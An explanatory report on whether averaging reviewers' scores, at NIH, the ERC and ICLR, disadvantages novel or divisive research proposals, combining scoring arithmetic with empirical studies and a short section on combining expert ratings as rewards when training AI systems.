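# Does averaging expert ratings penalize novel and contested research?

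## How are research proposals scored, and what is the complaint?

In peer review of research proposals, funders ask experts in a field which projects deserve money. Most public funders of science rely on it, and scientific conferences choose papers in much the same way. Several reviewers score each proposal, and the funder combines their scores into one number, usually the average, called the mean score. The funder ranks proposals by mean score and funds them from the top down until the budget runs out. The score above which proposals get money is called the funding line.

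The US federal government put more than $95 billion into science in 2021, most of it after some form of peer review, as Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader note in *Choose Your Moments* (2023). Critics have long accused the agencies that spend this money of being too cautious, funding small, safe steps and rejecting radical ideas. Some of these critics blame the practice of averaging reviewers' scores.

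### How NIH scores a proposal

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of life-science research, spending over $30 billion a year on it. Carson and colleagues describe its review system as of 2023. Each application goes to a "study section", a panel of about twenty scientists. NIH picks two to five of them, based on their knowledge of the subject, to read the application closely and write critiques. It now requires at least three. These assigned reviewers score the application on several criteria, such as the importance of the problem and the soundness of the methods, and then give it an overall score for its likely impact on the field.

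No formula connects the criterion scores to the overall score. NIH tells reviewers to weigh the criteria as they see fit for each application, so one great strength can outweigh several faults. Two reviewers can agree that an idea is brilliant and its methods are weak, yet give very different overall scores.

The scale has nine points, and lower scores are better. In its guide for reviewers, NIH (2025) defines 1 as exceptional, 5 as average and 9 as poor. To make studies easier to compare, this report converts all such scales so that higher scores are better. NIH ratings are subtracted from ten, so the best score becomes 9 and the worst becomes 1.

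Averaging starts before the panel meets. Panels have generally discussed only the applications whose average preliminary score from the assigned reviewers is in the top half. With three assigned reviewers, one hostile reviewer's score counts for a third of that average. If an application falls into the bottom half, a reviewer who supports it may never get to argue for it at the meeting.

Discussion lasts only 13 to 14 minutes per proposal, according to a University of Oregon guide (2020). The assigned reviewers announce their scores, the lead reviewer explains the project and its strengths and weaknesses, and the other assigned reviewers add their views before the whole panel discusses it. The assigned reviewers then restate or revise their scores, and panel members who plan to vote outside that range say so. Before the meeting, NIH staff also look for any reviewer whose scores are out of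 line with the others, and if the difference persists, the chair makes sure the panel discusses it. NIH presents this as a guard against one person having undue influence. It applies equally to a lone enthusiast and a lone critic, and it probably brings some scores closer together before anyone votes.

Then every member without a conflict of interest votes in private, including the many who did not review the application in detail. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, staff average the votes, round the result to one decimal place and multiply by ten. An average of 1.34 on NIH's own scale becomes 1.3 and then 13, which is 87 on the converted scale, where 90 is the best possible score.

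The funding institute has traditionally funded proposals in order of score. Carson and colleagues cite figures showing that about five percent of awards are made out of order, either because a project suits the institute's mission or because staff judge it better than its score. As an indication of where a funding line can fall, the National Library of Medicine (NLM) has told experienced investigators that applications with a converted score of 70 or better are the most likely to succeed. A score of 70 can come from twenty votes of 7, or from ten votes of 9 combined with ten of 5.

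### What changed in 2025 and 2026

NIH has altered a good deal around the average since 2023. It still computes the average.

For most research grant applications due on or after January 25, 2025, NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* replaces five separately scored criteria with three factors. Reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility, and they judge the team's expertise and resources only as sufficient or not. Innovation, which used to have its own score, now counts as part of importance. Where feasibility is in doubt, reviewers should consider whether the potential for major advances balances the doubt. This instruction is for individual reviewers and doesn't cover what to do when their judgments differ.

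NIH made a bigger change at the funding stage. About half of its institutes and centers had used "paylines", score cutoffs within which they normally funded applications. NIH (2025) told them to stop relying on paylines from the January 2026 funding round and to weigh scores alongside the written critiques, their strategic plans and their budgets. Carson and colleagues' description of funding in strict rank order therefore no longer matches NIH policy, though a good mean score still helps.

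Panels also discuss fewer applications than they used to. A lapse in federal funding in late 2025 left NIH with a backlog of missed meetings, and the number of applications then reached record levels. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels discuss only 30 to 35 percent of applications, at least through the January 2027 round. An application in the middle third can still win funding without any discussion. The summary of each review now includes a sentence on how close the committee's vote came to consensus. Staff could already spot a split by reading the critiques, but the score doesn't show it.

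In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) went further, proposing to withhold final scores from applicants and from the staff who recommend awards. They would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or "not discussed". Panels would vote as before, and NIH would still average the votes, but only to sort applications into these categories. Within the top quarter, a slightly lower mean would no longer count against a proposal that split its panel. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that peer review would become an eligibility screen and that administrative priorities would have more influence over which projects get funded. The comment period closed on October 13, and in early November the plan was still a proposal.

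Competition for NIH funding has become much harder. In the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, puts the overall success rate at about 13 percent in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20 percent in recent years. Applications used to be able to count on funding if they ranked in roughly the top 9 percent, but that share has shrunk to the top 4 percent. The blogger blames much of the fall on a change in how NIH pays for multi-year grants. When a proposal must rank near the very top of its panel, a low score from even one reviewer can keep it from being funded.

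### The complaint, in two parts

Suppose a funder supports proposals with an average score of at least 7, and three reviewers score each of two proposals. The first gets 7, 7 and 7 and is funded. The second gets 9, 7 and 2, which averages 6, so it is rejected even though one expert thought it exceptional. People who complain about averaging usually have something like the second proposal in mind. They suspect that ideas which later transform a field get similarly divided scores when a panel first reviews them.

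Marginal Revolution's *A Vision of Metascience* (2022) quotes an essay in which Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu float an alternative to averaging called "fund-by-variance", under which a funder would support only proposals that some reviewers love and others hate. One reason they give is that a funder may prefer a modest chance of an exceptional success to a high chance of a modest one. Official bodies also worry that funding is too cautious, though they don't necessarily support this remedy. The board that oversees the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, wants the agency to pursue "more bold research with high reward potential", as NSF (2025) reported.

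The complaint combines two claims. Carson and colleagues write that more novel ideas are "less likely to gain consistently high ratings across evaluators". A proposal can fail to get consistently high ratings because its ratings are not high or because they vary between evaluators.

Suppose the typical reviewer gives an unconventional proposal a lower score than a conventional one of equal merit, and all three reviewers on a panel give it a 5. Averaging does no harm here, because the median and the highest score are also 5, and no other way of combining the ratings would give the proposal more than a 5. A funder that wanted to help would have to change who reviews or what reviewers look for. It would also have to show that the merit really was equal, since low scores for unusual work aren't unfair if unusual work tends to be worse.

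Suppose instead that unusual work divides reviewers. Scores of 9, 7 and 2 have the same mean as 6, 6 and 6, so a funder who looks only at the mean treats the two proposals alike. This penalizes the divided proposal only if the split itself is a sign of value, for instance if proposals with divided scores produce more than their share of great successes. Anyone who wants to reward disagreement has to assume that it is such a sign, which is an empirical claim that could be false.

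Both claims could be true, and people often treat evidence for either as evidence for the whole complaint. NIH's records would be the natural place to test them, but according to Carson and colleagues, the agency has not been willing to give researchers individual reviewers' scores, and the National Science Foundation is similarly reluctant. Carson and colleagues instead ran an experiment with hypothetical scores, and much of the other evidence comes from smaller funders, conferences and simulated panels.

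### Novelty, risk, disagreement and contested work

Writers on this subject often use four ideas as if they were one. A project can have any of them without the other three.

Novelty is how far an idea departs from existing work. Researchers measure it in different ways, and a result about one measure may not hold for another. For example, a team might want to date old manuscripts with a cheap chemical test that nobody else has thought of using on ink, and might already have made it work on several sample pages. The idea is new, but it will very probably succeed, and a panel could easily agree on its worth.

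Risk is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. If two trials of a familiar type of drug have succeeded and two have failed, a fifth trial is risky but not novel. Reviewers who know the field may all put its chance of success at about half and give the proposal a 6.

Reviewer disagreement is the spread of scores on one proposal. A routine survey might receive 9, 7 and 2 because one reviewer is generous with everybody and another misread the budget. Researchers describe such a spread in several ways. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest score, here 7. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean: the distances are 3, 1 and 4, their squares add up to 26, and a third of that is about 8.7. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.9, which brings the figure back to the units of the scale. (Some studies divide by one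 less than the number of scores, which gives slightly larger values.)

Contested work is work on which competent experts disagree for reasons they can state. Its scores need not vary widely. Suppose two schools of economists dispute how to estimate the effect of minimum wages, and a researcher from one school proposes to extend a standard series of estimates by another year. If every panel member belongs to the same school, the scores will agree even though the field is split, and that agreement mostly reflects who was on the panel. Scores can also vary widely without a dispute, as with the survey whose budget was misread, so a funder who sees only the scores cannot tell whether experts dispute the work.

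### Why the question now concerns AI

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely in future. The score is called the reward. For a mathematical proof in the right format, a computer can supply it by checking each step. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, often allows no such check. An argument that some method will keep a much more capable system honest may persuade its readers and still be wrong, and they may not find out until such a system exists. AI systems now produce research of this kind, and ratings by human experts are an obvious candidate for the reward. A developer who uses them has to decide how to combine the ratings when the experts differ, just as a funder does, but a bad choice has larger consequences. A grant panel that undervalues an odd proposal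 loses only that proposal, and its author can try another funder, whereas the same mistake in training makes the system less likely to come up with odd proposals at all.

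## How can an average work against a proposal that divides reviewers?

Scores of 9, 9 and 3 have the same average as scores of 7, 7 and 7, so averaging does not in itself penalize disagreement. If proposals that divide reviewers do worse under averaging, the reason must be something other than the calculation, such as the scoring scale or the height of the funding line.

### The ceiling on disagreement

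Nobody can give more than a 9 on a nine-point scale, so a proposal reaches a very high mean only if almost every reviewer scores it highly. More exactly, if scores run from a to b and their mean is m, their standard deviation cannot exceed the square root of (m − a)(b − m).

For any score x on a scale from a to b, (x − a)(b − x) is at least zero, because neither factor can be negative. Rearranging gives x² ≤ (a + b)x − ab. Averaging over the reviewers shows that the mean of the squared scores is at most (a + b)m − ab, where m is the mean score. The variance equals the mean of the squared scores minus m², so it is at most (a + b)m − ab − m², which factors into (m − a)(b − m). The variance reaches this limit only when every reviewer gives either the lowest or highest mark.

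On a scale from 1 to 9, the largest possible standard deviation is 4 when the mean is 5, about 3.5 when it is 7 and about 2.6 when it is 8. Reaching 2.6 with a mean of 8 takes a panel in which seven reviewers out of eight give a 9 and the eighth gives a 1. For a panel of three, the most divided set of whole-number scores with a mean of 8 is 9, 9 and 6, which has a standard deviation of only 1.4. A funder that uses three reviewers and requires a mean of at least 8 will therefore never fund a proposal that any of them scored below 6. If it requires a mean of only 7, a proposal can be funded despite one score of 3. Raising the required mean makes a funder less tolerant of dissent as well as more selective, whether or not anyone intended that.

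The ceiling can also lower the mean. Suppose reviewers' private opinions of two proposals both average 8 and follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first proposal and 2 for the second. Any reviewer whose opinion is above 9 has to give a 9, which lowers the first proposal's expected score to about 7.9 and the second's to about 7.6. The divisive proposal loses more because the ceiling lowers its admirers' scores further, while its critics still have room to score it low.

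### How one low score sinks a proposal

If proposals are scored from 1 to 9 and need an average of 7 to be funded, a score of 1 is six points below the funding line and a 9 is only two points above it, so it takes three 9s to offset a single 1. If the line is 8, it takes seven. Whenever the line is above the middle of the scale, one reviewer giving the lowest score hurts a proposal's chances more than one giving the highest score helps them.

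If a proposal needs a mean score of 7 to pass and two reviewers give it an 8, the third must give it at least a 5. A third score of 1 lowers the mean to 5.7. One enthusiastic reviewer has less power over the result. When two reviewers give a 5 and the third gives a 9, the mean is 6.3 and the proposal still fails. A single high score can raise the mean to 7 only if the other two reviewers already rate the proposal at about 6.

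Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, warn that ranking by the mean lets one panel member "sink" an application with a low score. They studied 227 funded applications, out of 2,063 submitted to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Most were scored by large panels, with a median of ten reviewers. Among the funded applications, the standard deviation of the scores closely tracked the worst score an application received (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match) and had almost no relation to the best score (0.05). The most contentious ones were therefore generally popular applications with at least one detractor. Applications with only one admirer were unlikely to be funded, so they are missing from the sample.

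How much damage one reviewer can do depends on the number of votes. In a full NIH panel of twenty, nineteen 8s and a single 1 average 7.65, so the hostile vote costs about a third of a point. Among the three assigned reviewers, whose early average largely decides whether the panel discusses an application, the same hostile score costs more than two points. A lone critic is therefore most powerful before the meeting, though with NIH money as scarce as it now is, a third of a point at the end may be enough. (A median would ignore the 1 in both cases.)

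Rejected proposals with a supporter on the panel are fairly common. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) examined reviewers' votes in four sections of a Swiss National Science Foundation call. Of 239 unfunded proposals, 53 (22 percent) had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line. The count doesn't show whether each was a good proposal that a hostile reviewer rated low or a mediocre one that happened to get a generous reviewer.

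### Chance helps weak proposals and hurts strong ones

A panel of three is a small sample of the people who could have reviewed a proposal. The proposal's true mean is the average score that all of those people would give it. The panel's average will be somewhat above or below the true mean, and the gap is likely to be larger when reviewers differ more.

Suppose a proposal has a true mean of 6, the funding line is 7, and three reviewers score independently, with normally distributed scores. The standard deviation of their average is that of a single score divided by the square root of 3. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average has one of 0.58. The line is then 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, and the proposal reaches it about 4 percent of the time. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2, the average has one of 1.15, the line is only 0.87 standard deviations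 above the mean, and the chance of funding is about 19 percent. The proposal that divides reviewers is more than four times as likely to be funded as the one on which they agree, although both have a true mean of 6.

The effect reverses for a proposal that deserves to pass. If its true mean is 8, chance variation in its scores can only prevent funding, and a wider spread makes that more likely.

| True mean | Chance of funding, standard deviation 1 | Chance of funding, standard deviation 2 |
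|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 6 | 4% | 19% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 96% | 81% |

The 81 percent is slightly too high because the calculation allows scores above 9. Adding reviewers would weaken the effect. With twelve reviewers, the divisive proposal with a true mean of 6 has a 4 percent chance, the same as its uncontroversial rival had with three.

The two standard deviations are realistic for machine-learning conferences, which have better public data than grant agencies. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares individual human ratings with the average of nearly fifty simulated reviewers per paper. The root-mean-square difference was about 1.5 points at NeurIPS and 1.7 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), two of the field's largest conferences. *DeepInstructor* (2026) found that a paper's highest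 and lowest ICLR scores differ by 3.1 points on average, and by four or more points in about half of papers. Four reviewers whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 would produce an average gap of about 3.1 points.

Whether noisier ratings help or hurt a group of proposals depends on what share of proposals a funder can support. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) worked out the general case for two groups of candidates with the same distribution of true quality, where the selector's estimates are noisier for one group. If the selector takes the top-rated candidates and has room for fewer than half, the noisier group gets more than its share of places, because noise spreads its ratings in both directions and puts more of them at the very top. If there is room for more than half, the noisier group gets less than its share.

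Because grant agencies fund only a small share of proposals, plain averaging would fund too many divisive ones if they were as good on average as the rest and reviewers scored them without bias. This counts against the simplest complaint, that averaging funds too few divisive proposals. But averaging could still miss breakthroughs, because the extra places go mostly to proposals with lucky scores. Emelianov and colleagues prove that forcing equal selection rates on the two groups would raise the average quality of the candidates selected. A divisive proposal with a true mean of 8 faces a 19 percent risk of rejection, against 4 percent for one with the same true mean that reviewers agree about.

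By the same arithmetic, a lone supporter is weak evidence that reviewers have overlooked an excellent proposal. If three reviewers score a proposal with a true mean of 6, at least one will give it 7 or more about 40 percent of the time when the standard deviation is 1, and 67 percent of the time when it is 2. Wang found that 62 percent of 10,625 papers rejected at ICLR had at least one score at or above the estimated acceptance threshold. Ordinary scatter in the scores could produce a figure like that without any real dispute about the papers.

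### What deciders add to the average

The discussion so far has assumed that the mean score alone decides the outcome. At many institutions, a person reads the scores and then decides, and that person may care about the spread. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) describes such a process at ICLR, where reviewers score each paper and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, decides when the scores leave the outcome open. In the band of papers closest to the threshold, the share accepted rises from roughly 12 percent at the lower edge to 86 percent at the upper edge. The mean matters a great deal even there, but it leaves the chair plenty of discretion.

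In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) tested whether disagreement among reviewers is associated with acceptance, using 23,444 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, excluding 2020. They sorted the papers by mean score on the conference's ten-point scale into a high group (above 6), a borderline group (5 to 6) and a low group (below 5). Within each group, they estimated how the odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) changed with the variance of a paper's scores. Each extra point of variance was associated with lower odds of acceptance in the high group (multiplied by 0.79), little change in the borderline group (0.97) and higher odds in the low group (1.23).

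Increasing the standard deviation of a paper's ratings from 1 to 2 adds three points of variance. The estimate implies that this would lower a high-scoring paper's chance of acceptance from 93 percent, roughly the average for that group, to about 87 percent. A low-scoring paper's chance would rise from 7 percent to about 12 percent.

Disagreement would go with rejection among high-scoring papers and with acceptance among low-scoring ones even if every area chair looked only at the mean, because a paper's mean limits how far its scores can spread. The high group runs from just above 6 to 10. Papers with a mean of 9 cannot have widely spread scores, and chairs accept nearly all of them. Papers with a mean of 6.5 can have a wide spread, and chairs accept fewer of them. In the low group, a paper with a mean of 2 has little room for disagreement and almost no chance of acceptance, while one with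 a mean of 4.5 has more of both. The study's groups are too broad to rule out this explanation, so the pattern doesn't establish that chairs punish disagreement in good papers and reward it in weak ones.

Closer comparisons suggest that the pattern is at least partly real. Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, compared combinations of scores near the borderline at ICLR 2025 that at least thirty papers shared. When the mean was slightly above the borderline, papers with a narrow range of scores did better. When it was slightly below, papers with a wide range did better. Jung and colleagues' borderline group straddles the threshold, so these opposite effects could largely cancel out, which would explain why they found so little there. Yang and colleagues suggest that one strong advocate can rescue a paper just below the line, while persistent disagreement about a paper just above it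 looks like an unresolved problem. They say the pattern needs further validation.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, controlled for the mean more thoroughly, fitting a separate flexible curve for each year across 48,800 papers. Six other signals, including the spread of the ratings, together still helped to predict acceptance, far more than chance would produce. This supports the idea that chairs consider more than the mean, but because the six signals were tested together, it doesn't show how chairs treat disagreement.

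Rebuttals may also narrow the spread of scores on accepted papers. ICLR reviewers can change their scores after authors reply, and according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), the other reviewers' ratings are among the strongest predictors of such changes. An author who answers a critic well may bring that critic's score closer to the others and also persuade the chair to accept the paper. The accepted paper would then have a narrow spread even if the chair did not penalize disagreement.

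The ICLR evidence makes it likely that some deciders modestly penalize disagreement in papers just above the acceptance line, a penalty that is not part of the mean, and modestly reward it in papers just below. Grant panels may be more inclined to penalize it. Wang cites Lane and colleagues (2022), who found that negative information from one reviewer carries disproportionate weight in group evaluation. Wang also cites Carpenter and colleagues (2015), who found that discussion moved about one application in ten across a notional funding line, more often down than up. In contrast, program directors at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, tend to favor proposals that split the reviewers.

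## Do reviewers give unconventional work lower scores?

Combining scores differently won't help unconventional proposals if the typical reviewer gives them lower scores. Researchers can't easily test whether those lower scores are unfair, because nobody can observe the quality of a project that hasn't happened yet.

### A controlled test at a medical school

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) redesigned the first round of a real grant competition at a US medical school. The round drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The twelve with the highest average scores each won $2,500 and a better chance in a second round worth $1 million. The team recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school's faculty, some of whom had never published on these diseases, and gave each 15 randomly chosen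 proposals. This produced 2,130 ratings, about 14 per proposal. The evaluators worked alone, without knowing who had written the proposals, and scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, care or research.

To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with about twelve keywords from the National Library of Medicine's standard list for indexing medical papers. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had not appeared together in any earlier paper in PubMed, the library's database of biomedical research. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so a proposal with 11 new pairs would have a novelty of one sixth. This measure picks up unusual combinations of topics and methods, but it would miss a claim that a well-studied hormone has the opposite of the effect described in textbooks, because the keywords would already have appeared together.

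The most novel proposal's expected score was 2.67 points lower than the least novel one's, or about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). Scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, and the drop occurred mostly among the most novel fifth. According to the abstract of an earlier version, posted by the Innovation Growth Lab, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

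The figure of 2.67 is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but they couldn't randomize novelty, so they had to adjust for other differences between proposals, such as topic, length, number of references and the author's publication record. They had the necessary data only for applicants from their own university, which left 689 ratings. At 14 ratings per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, with perhaps ten in the most novel fifth. Before any adjustment, novelty and score were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.03), so the penalty depends on adjusting for the right things. The penalty barely changed when the team added more measures of the author's record, which counts in its favor.

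Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. This finding uses all 2,130 ratings, and random assignment gives it much firmer support. The team measured closeness by comparing each proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers, and the closest evaluators scored about one point lower than the most distant ones. Funders usually choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, so they are probably choosing the toughest critics. This effect is separate from novelty, since specialists also give conventional proposals lower scores. An unusual proposal that falls between fields might even gain, because no reviewer would know enough to see all its faults.

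### Why would evaluators mark novel proposals down?

Boudreau and colleagues considered whether evaluators were protecting their own interests, for instance by marking down rivals. If so, evaluators should have given the harshest scores to proposals that were both novel and close to their own work, since those are the most threatening. The researchers found no such pattern. The effect of closeness also did not differ detectably between senior and junior evaluators or between men and women.

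They also found that scores for novel proposals had a lower average but the same spread as scores for other proposals. If novelty only made proposals harder to judge, the scores would have spread more widely around the same average.

Boudreau and colleagues favor the explanation that expert thinking has limits. On this account, specialists find more faults in work from their own field because they know what tends to go wrong there, and they misread novel proposals because they rely on mental models built from established work. This explanation fits all the results, but nobody in the experiment observed an evaluator misreading anything, and much of its support comes from evidence against other explanations. A dislike of unknown odds would also explain the novelty penalty, as would a real difference in quality, which Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out.

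### Applicants with unconventional track records

Few funders let researchers read rejected proposals, so several teams have studied applicants' earlier papers instead. The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research, so the ERC ought to welcome people with an unconventional record. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) analyzed about 8,700 applications to the ERC from 2007 to 2013. About one applicant in seven had, in the previous five years, published at least one paper among the most novel 1 percent in its field. In their measure, a paper is novel if it cites a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it gets more credit when those journals are far apart in subject.

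Applicants with a highly novel paper won grants about as often as everyone else. But they were also more likely to have a very highly cited paper, which panels strongly favored. They did worse than applicants from the same field, country and career stage who had similar citation records and had published as much. For an applicant with a 10 percent chance of funding, close to the ERC's average, the estimates imply that a highly novel paper lowers the chance to about 7 percent. A highly cited paper raises it to about 20 percent, or to 15 percent if the applicant also has a highly novel paper.

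ERC panels first screen short proposals and CVs, then judge full proposals with help from outside reviewers. The penalty appeared at both stages. Veugelers and colleagues report that the penalty was larger for early-career applicants, although in the working paper the overall difference by career level is well within the margin of error. The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), adds that the penalty was larger for applicants outside the top host institutions. Its title replaces "risky" with "novel", which better describes what the team measured.

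The team did not see the proposals or the scores. An applicant with a novel paper may have proposed a conventional project, and panels may have reacted more to the CV than to the idea. Highly novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and to collect citations slowly, so their authors can look weaker than they are.

*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) used the same kind of novelty measure on all applications to Sinergia, a Swiss National Science Foundation program for collaborative and breakthrough research. Scientists with novel track records were more likely to apply, but reviewers gave them lower ratings on average and they were less likely to win funding. In a later article, Ayoubi and Pezzoni wrote that they had not shown whether the panels were justified. The foundation has since made its demand for novelty more explicit to applicants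 and reviewers.

### Risk and grant renewal at NIH

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) measured risk and novelty separately. They studied 103,164 funding cycles from 1980 to 2015 for NIH's R01 grant, the standard award for scientists who run their own laboratories. When a cycle ends, the scientist can compete to renew the grant. NIH renewed 45 percent of the grants.

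Azoulay and Greenblatt judged each project's risk in four ways, using the papers it had already produced. They then compared renewal rates for the riskiest 10% and the safest 10% of projects, adjusting for factors such as the investigator's age, earlier citations and past funding.

| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of riskiest tenth compared with safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap in citations between the grant's most and least successful papers | 9.5 points lower |
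| Disruption | A paper that later work cites without also citing its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Keyword pairs that the investigator had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Keyword pairs that no other funded proposal in the same institute, study section and year contained | 4.0 points lower |

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured a grant's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years. NIH renewed more novel grants more often, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risky grants. Adjusting for novelty did little to reduce the penalty for risk.

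Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that NIH avoids too many risks, though a funder may have good reasons to avoid some. One of their two arguments is that a funder should tolerate the most risk where it knows least about what success would be worth, as in new areas of research or with investigators who have no track record. They found that the penalty tended to be larger in those cases. The evidence on new areas is mixed, however, because the penalty clearly grew with novelty on only two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out.

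Their other argument is that papers from the riskier renewed grants went on to receive more citations in patents, which suggests that risky projects had to be better than safe ones to win renewal. For extreme outcomes, however, the result reversed after an adjustment for the grant's earlier productivity. The comparison also relies on averages, which a few very successful risky grants could raise even if the weakest risky grant that NIH renewed was no better than the weakest safe one. Comparing those borderline grants would be a fairer test.

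The data cover only projects that NIH had already funded once, and include no reviewers' scores. Azoulay and Greenblatt regard their estimates as a lower bound, because the boldest applicants may have failed at the first attempt or never applied. That is plausible, but some of their measures may also pick up ordinary reasons for not renewing a grant. For example, a project with a wide gap between its best and worst papers has at least one weak paper, and the panel may have turned down the renewal for that reason.

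Investigators who pivoted might also have been renewed less often because they lost interest in the old project and didn't apply. But Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that the renewal rate in their sample in 2015 (35.9 percent) was close to the share of renewal applications that NIH funded that year (34.5 percent), so most investigators probably do apply. They also found that the penalty for pivoting was much the same whether or not the original proposal had announced a change of direction.

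### What happens when reviewers see one another's scores

A reviewer who likes an unusual proposal may change their mind after learning that others don't. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two medical grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Each evaluator scored a proposal alone, then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other experts, and could revise their own score. The team had made up the ranges, so whether they were high or low did not depend on what other experts thought of the proposal.

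Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own lowered their scores by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45, both relative to evaluators who saw scores similar to their own. But the two groups differed in their initial scores, because evaluators who had given the top score couldn't see higher scores, and those who had given the bottom score couldn't see lower ones. Among evaluators whose first scores were in the middle of the scale, who could have seen either, the average changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a difference that chance could easily produce.

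Even the larger asymmetry has little effect on a mean. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal a 4 and an 8, then see each other's scores. If they move by 0.45 and 0.76, the scores become 4.45 and 7.24, and the mean drops from 6 to about 5.85. That could still matter near a funding line. Lane and colleagues looked separately at 160 ratings for which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. Evaluators lowered 25 percent of these ratings and raised 9 percent. The revisions would have changed four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other.

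In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores usually went back to the proposal and discussed its weaknesses, while those who had seen similar or higher scores were more likely to say they trusted their own judgment. Lane and colleagues did not measure how novel or risky the projects were, so their results apply to unconventional work only if such work tends to get mixed reviews.

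### Why do the findings conflict?

The answer depends largely on who judges novelty. ICLR reviewers in 2022 and 2023 rated the novelty of papers directly, and *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) compares those ratings with the conference's decisions. The conference accepted 88 of 100 papers that reviewers rated high for technical novelty, but only 1 of 100 that they rated low. Yet three automatic measures of novelty predicted acceptance about as well as chance. Reviewers who admire a paper probably also call it novel, so their ratings are weak evidence of how they treat work that departs from the existing literature.

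*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares 8,586 accepted and 13,716 rejected ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, using an index of how disruptive each paper later became. The two groups were almost equally disruptive on average, which suggests that reviewers neither favored nor penalized disruptive papers.

Similar measures of novelty can capture different things. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs of medical keywords that nobody had ever published, while Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that were up to three years old. A laboratory that takes up a fashionable technique two years after its invention would count as novel only on the second measure. (Azoulay and Greenblatt got similar results with a limit of one year.) *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), a study of education research, measures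 distance from proposals that the same division of the National Science Foundation had already funded, so an idea that is old in psychology can still count as novel in education.

The stage of review probably matters more. The evaluators in the medical school experiment were judging ideas that had no results yet, whereas a panel considering a renewal can see what the first grant produced. Journal reviewers also judge finished work, and a study of 49 journals found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted. Reviewers may doubt a very novel idea until somebody shows that it works, then give it credit for being new.

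Studying only funded projects could produce the same reversal. If panels hold novel proposals to a higher standard at the first application, the ones they fund will be unusually good, and NIH would renew them more often even if renewal panels ignored novelty. The higher renewal rate for novel grants is therefore compatible with a penalty at the first application.

Some other findings seem to favor peer review, but only in comparison with an alternative. According to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), competitive grants appear to produce more novel papers than block funding, which institutions receive without competing for each project. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) compared human reviewers with a ranking system based on GPT, OpenAI's language model. The papers that the humans ranked highest differed more in topic from others at the same conference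 than the system's top-ranked papers did. Human panels could do better than both alternatives and still undervalue novel proposals.

Most of this research lacks data on rejected applications, but a study from August 2026 includes some. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*, Qian and colleagues obtained all the proposals, funded and unfunded, that two large universities had submitted to federal agencies from 2021 to 2025. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) puts the number at 5,700. Proposals with more AI-written text were less distinctive, meaning closer to recently funded work, but NIH was more likely to fund them, according to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026). Reviewers may have preferred the familiar ideas or just the clearer writing,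 and Qian says the team can only speculate about the cause. Separating these explanations would require comparing equally well-written proposals that differ in how distinctive their ideas are.

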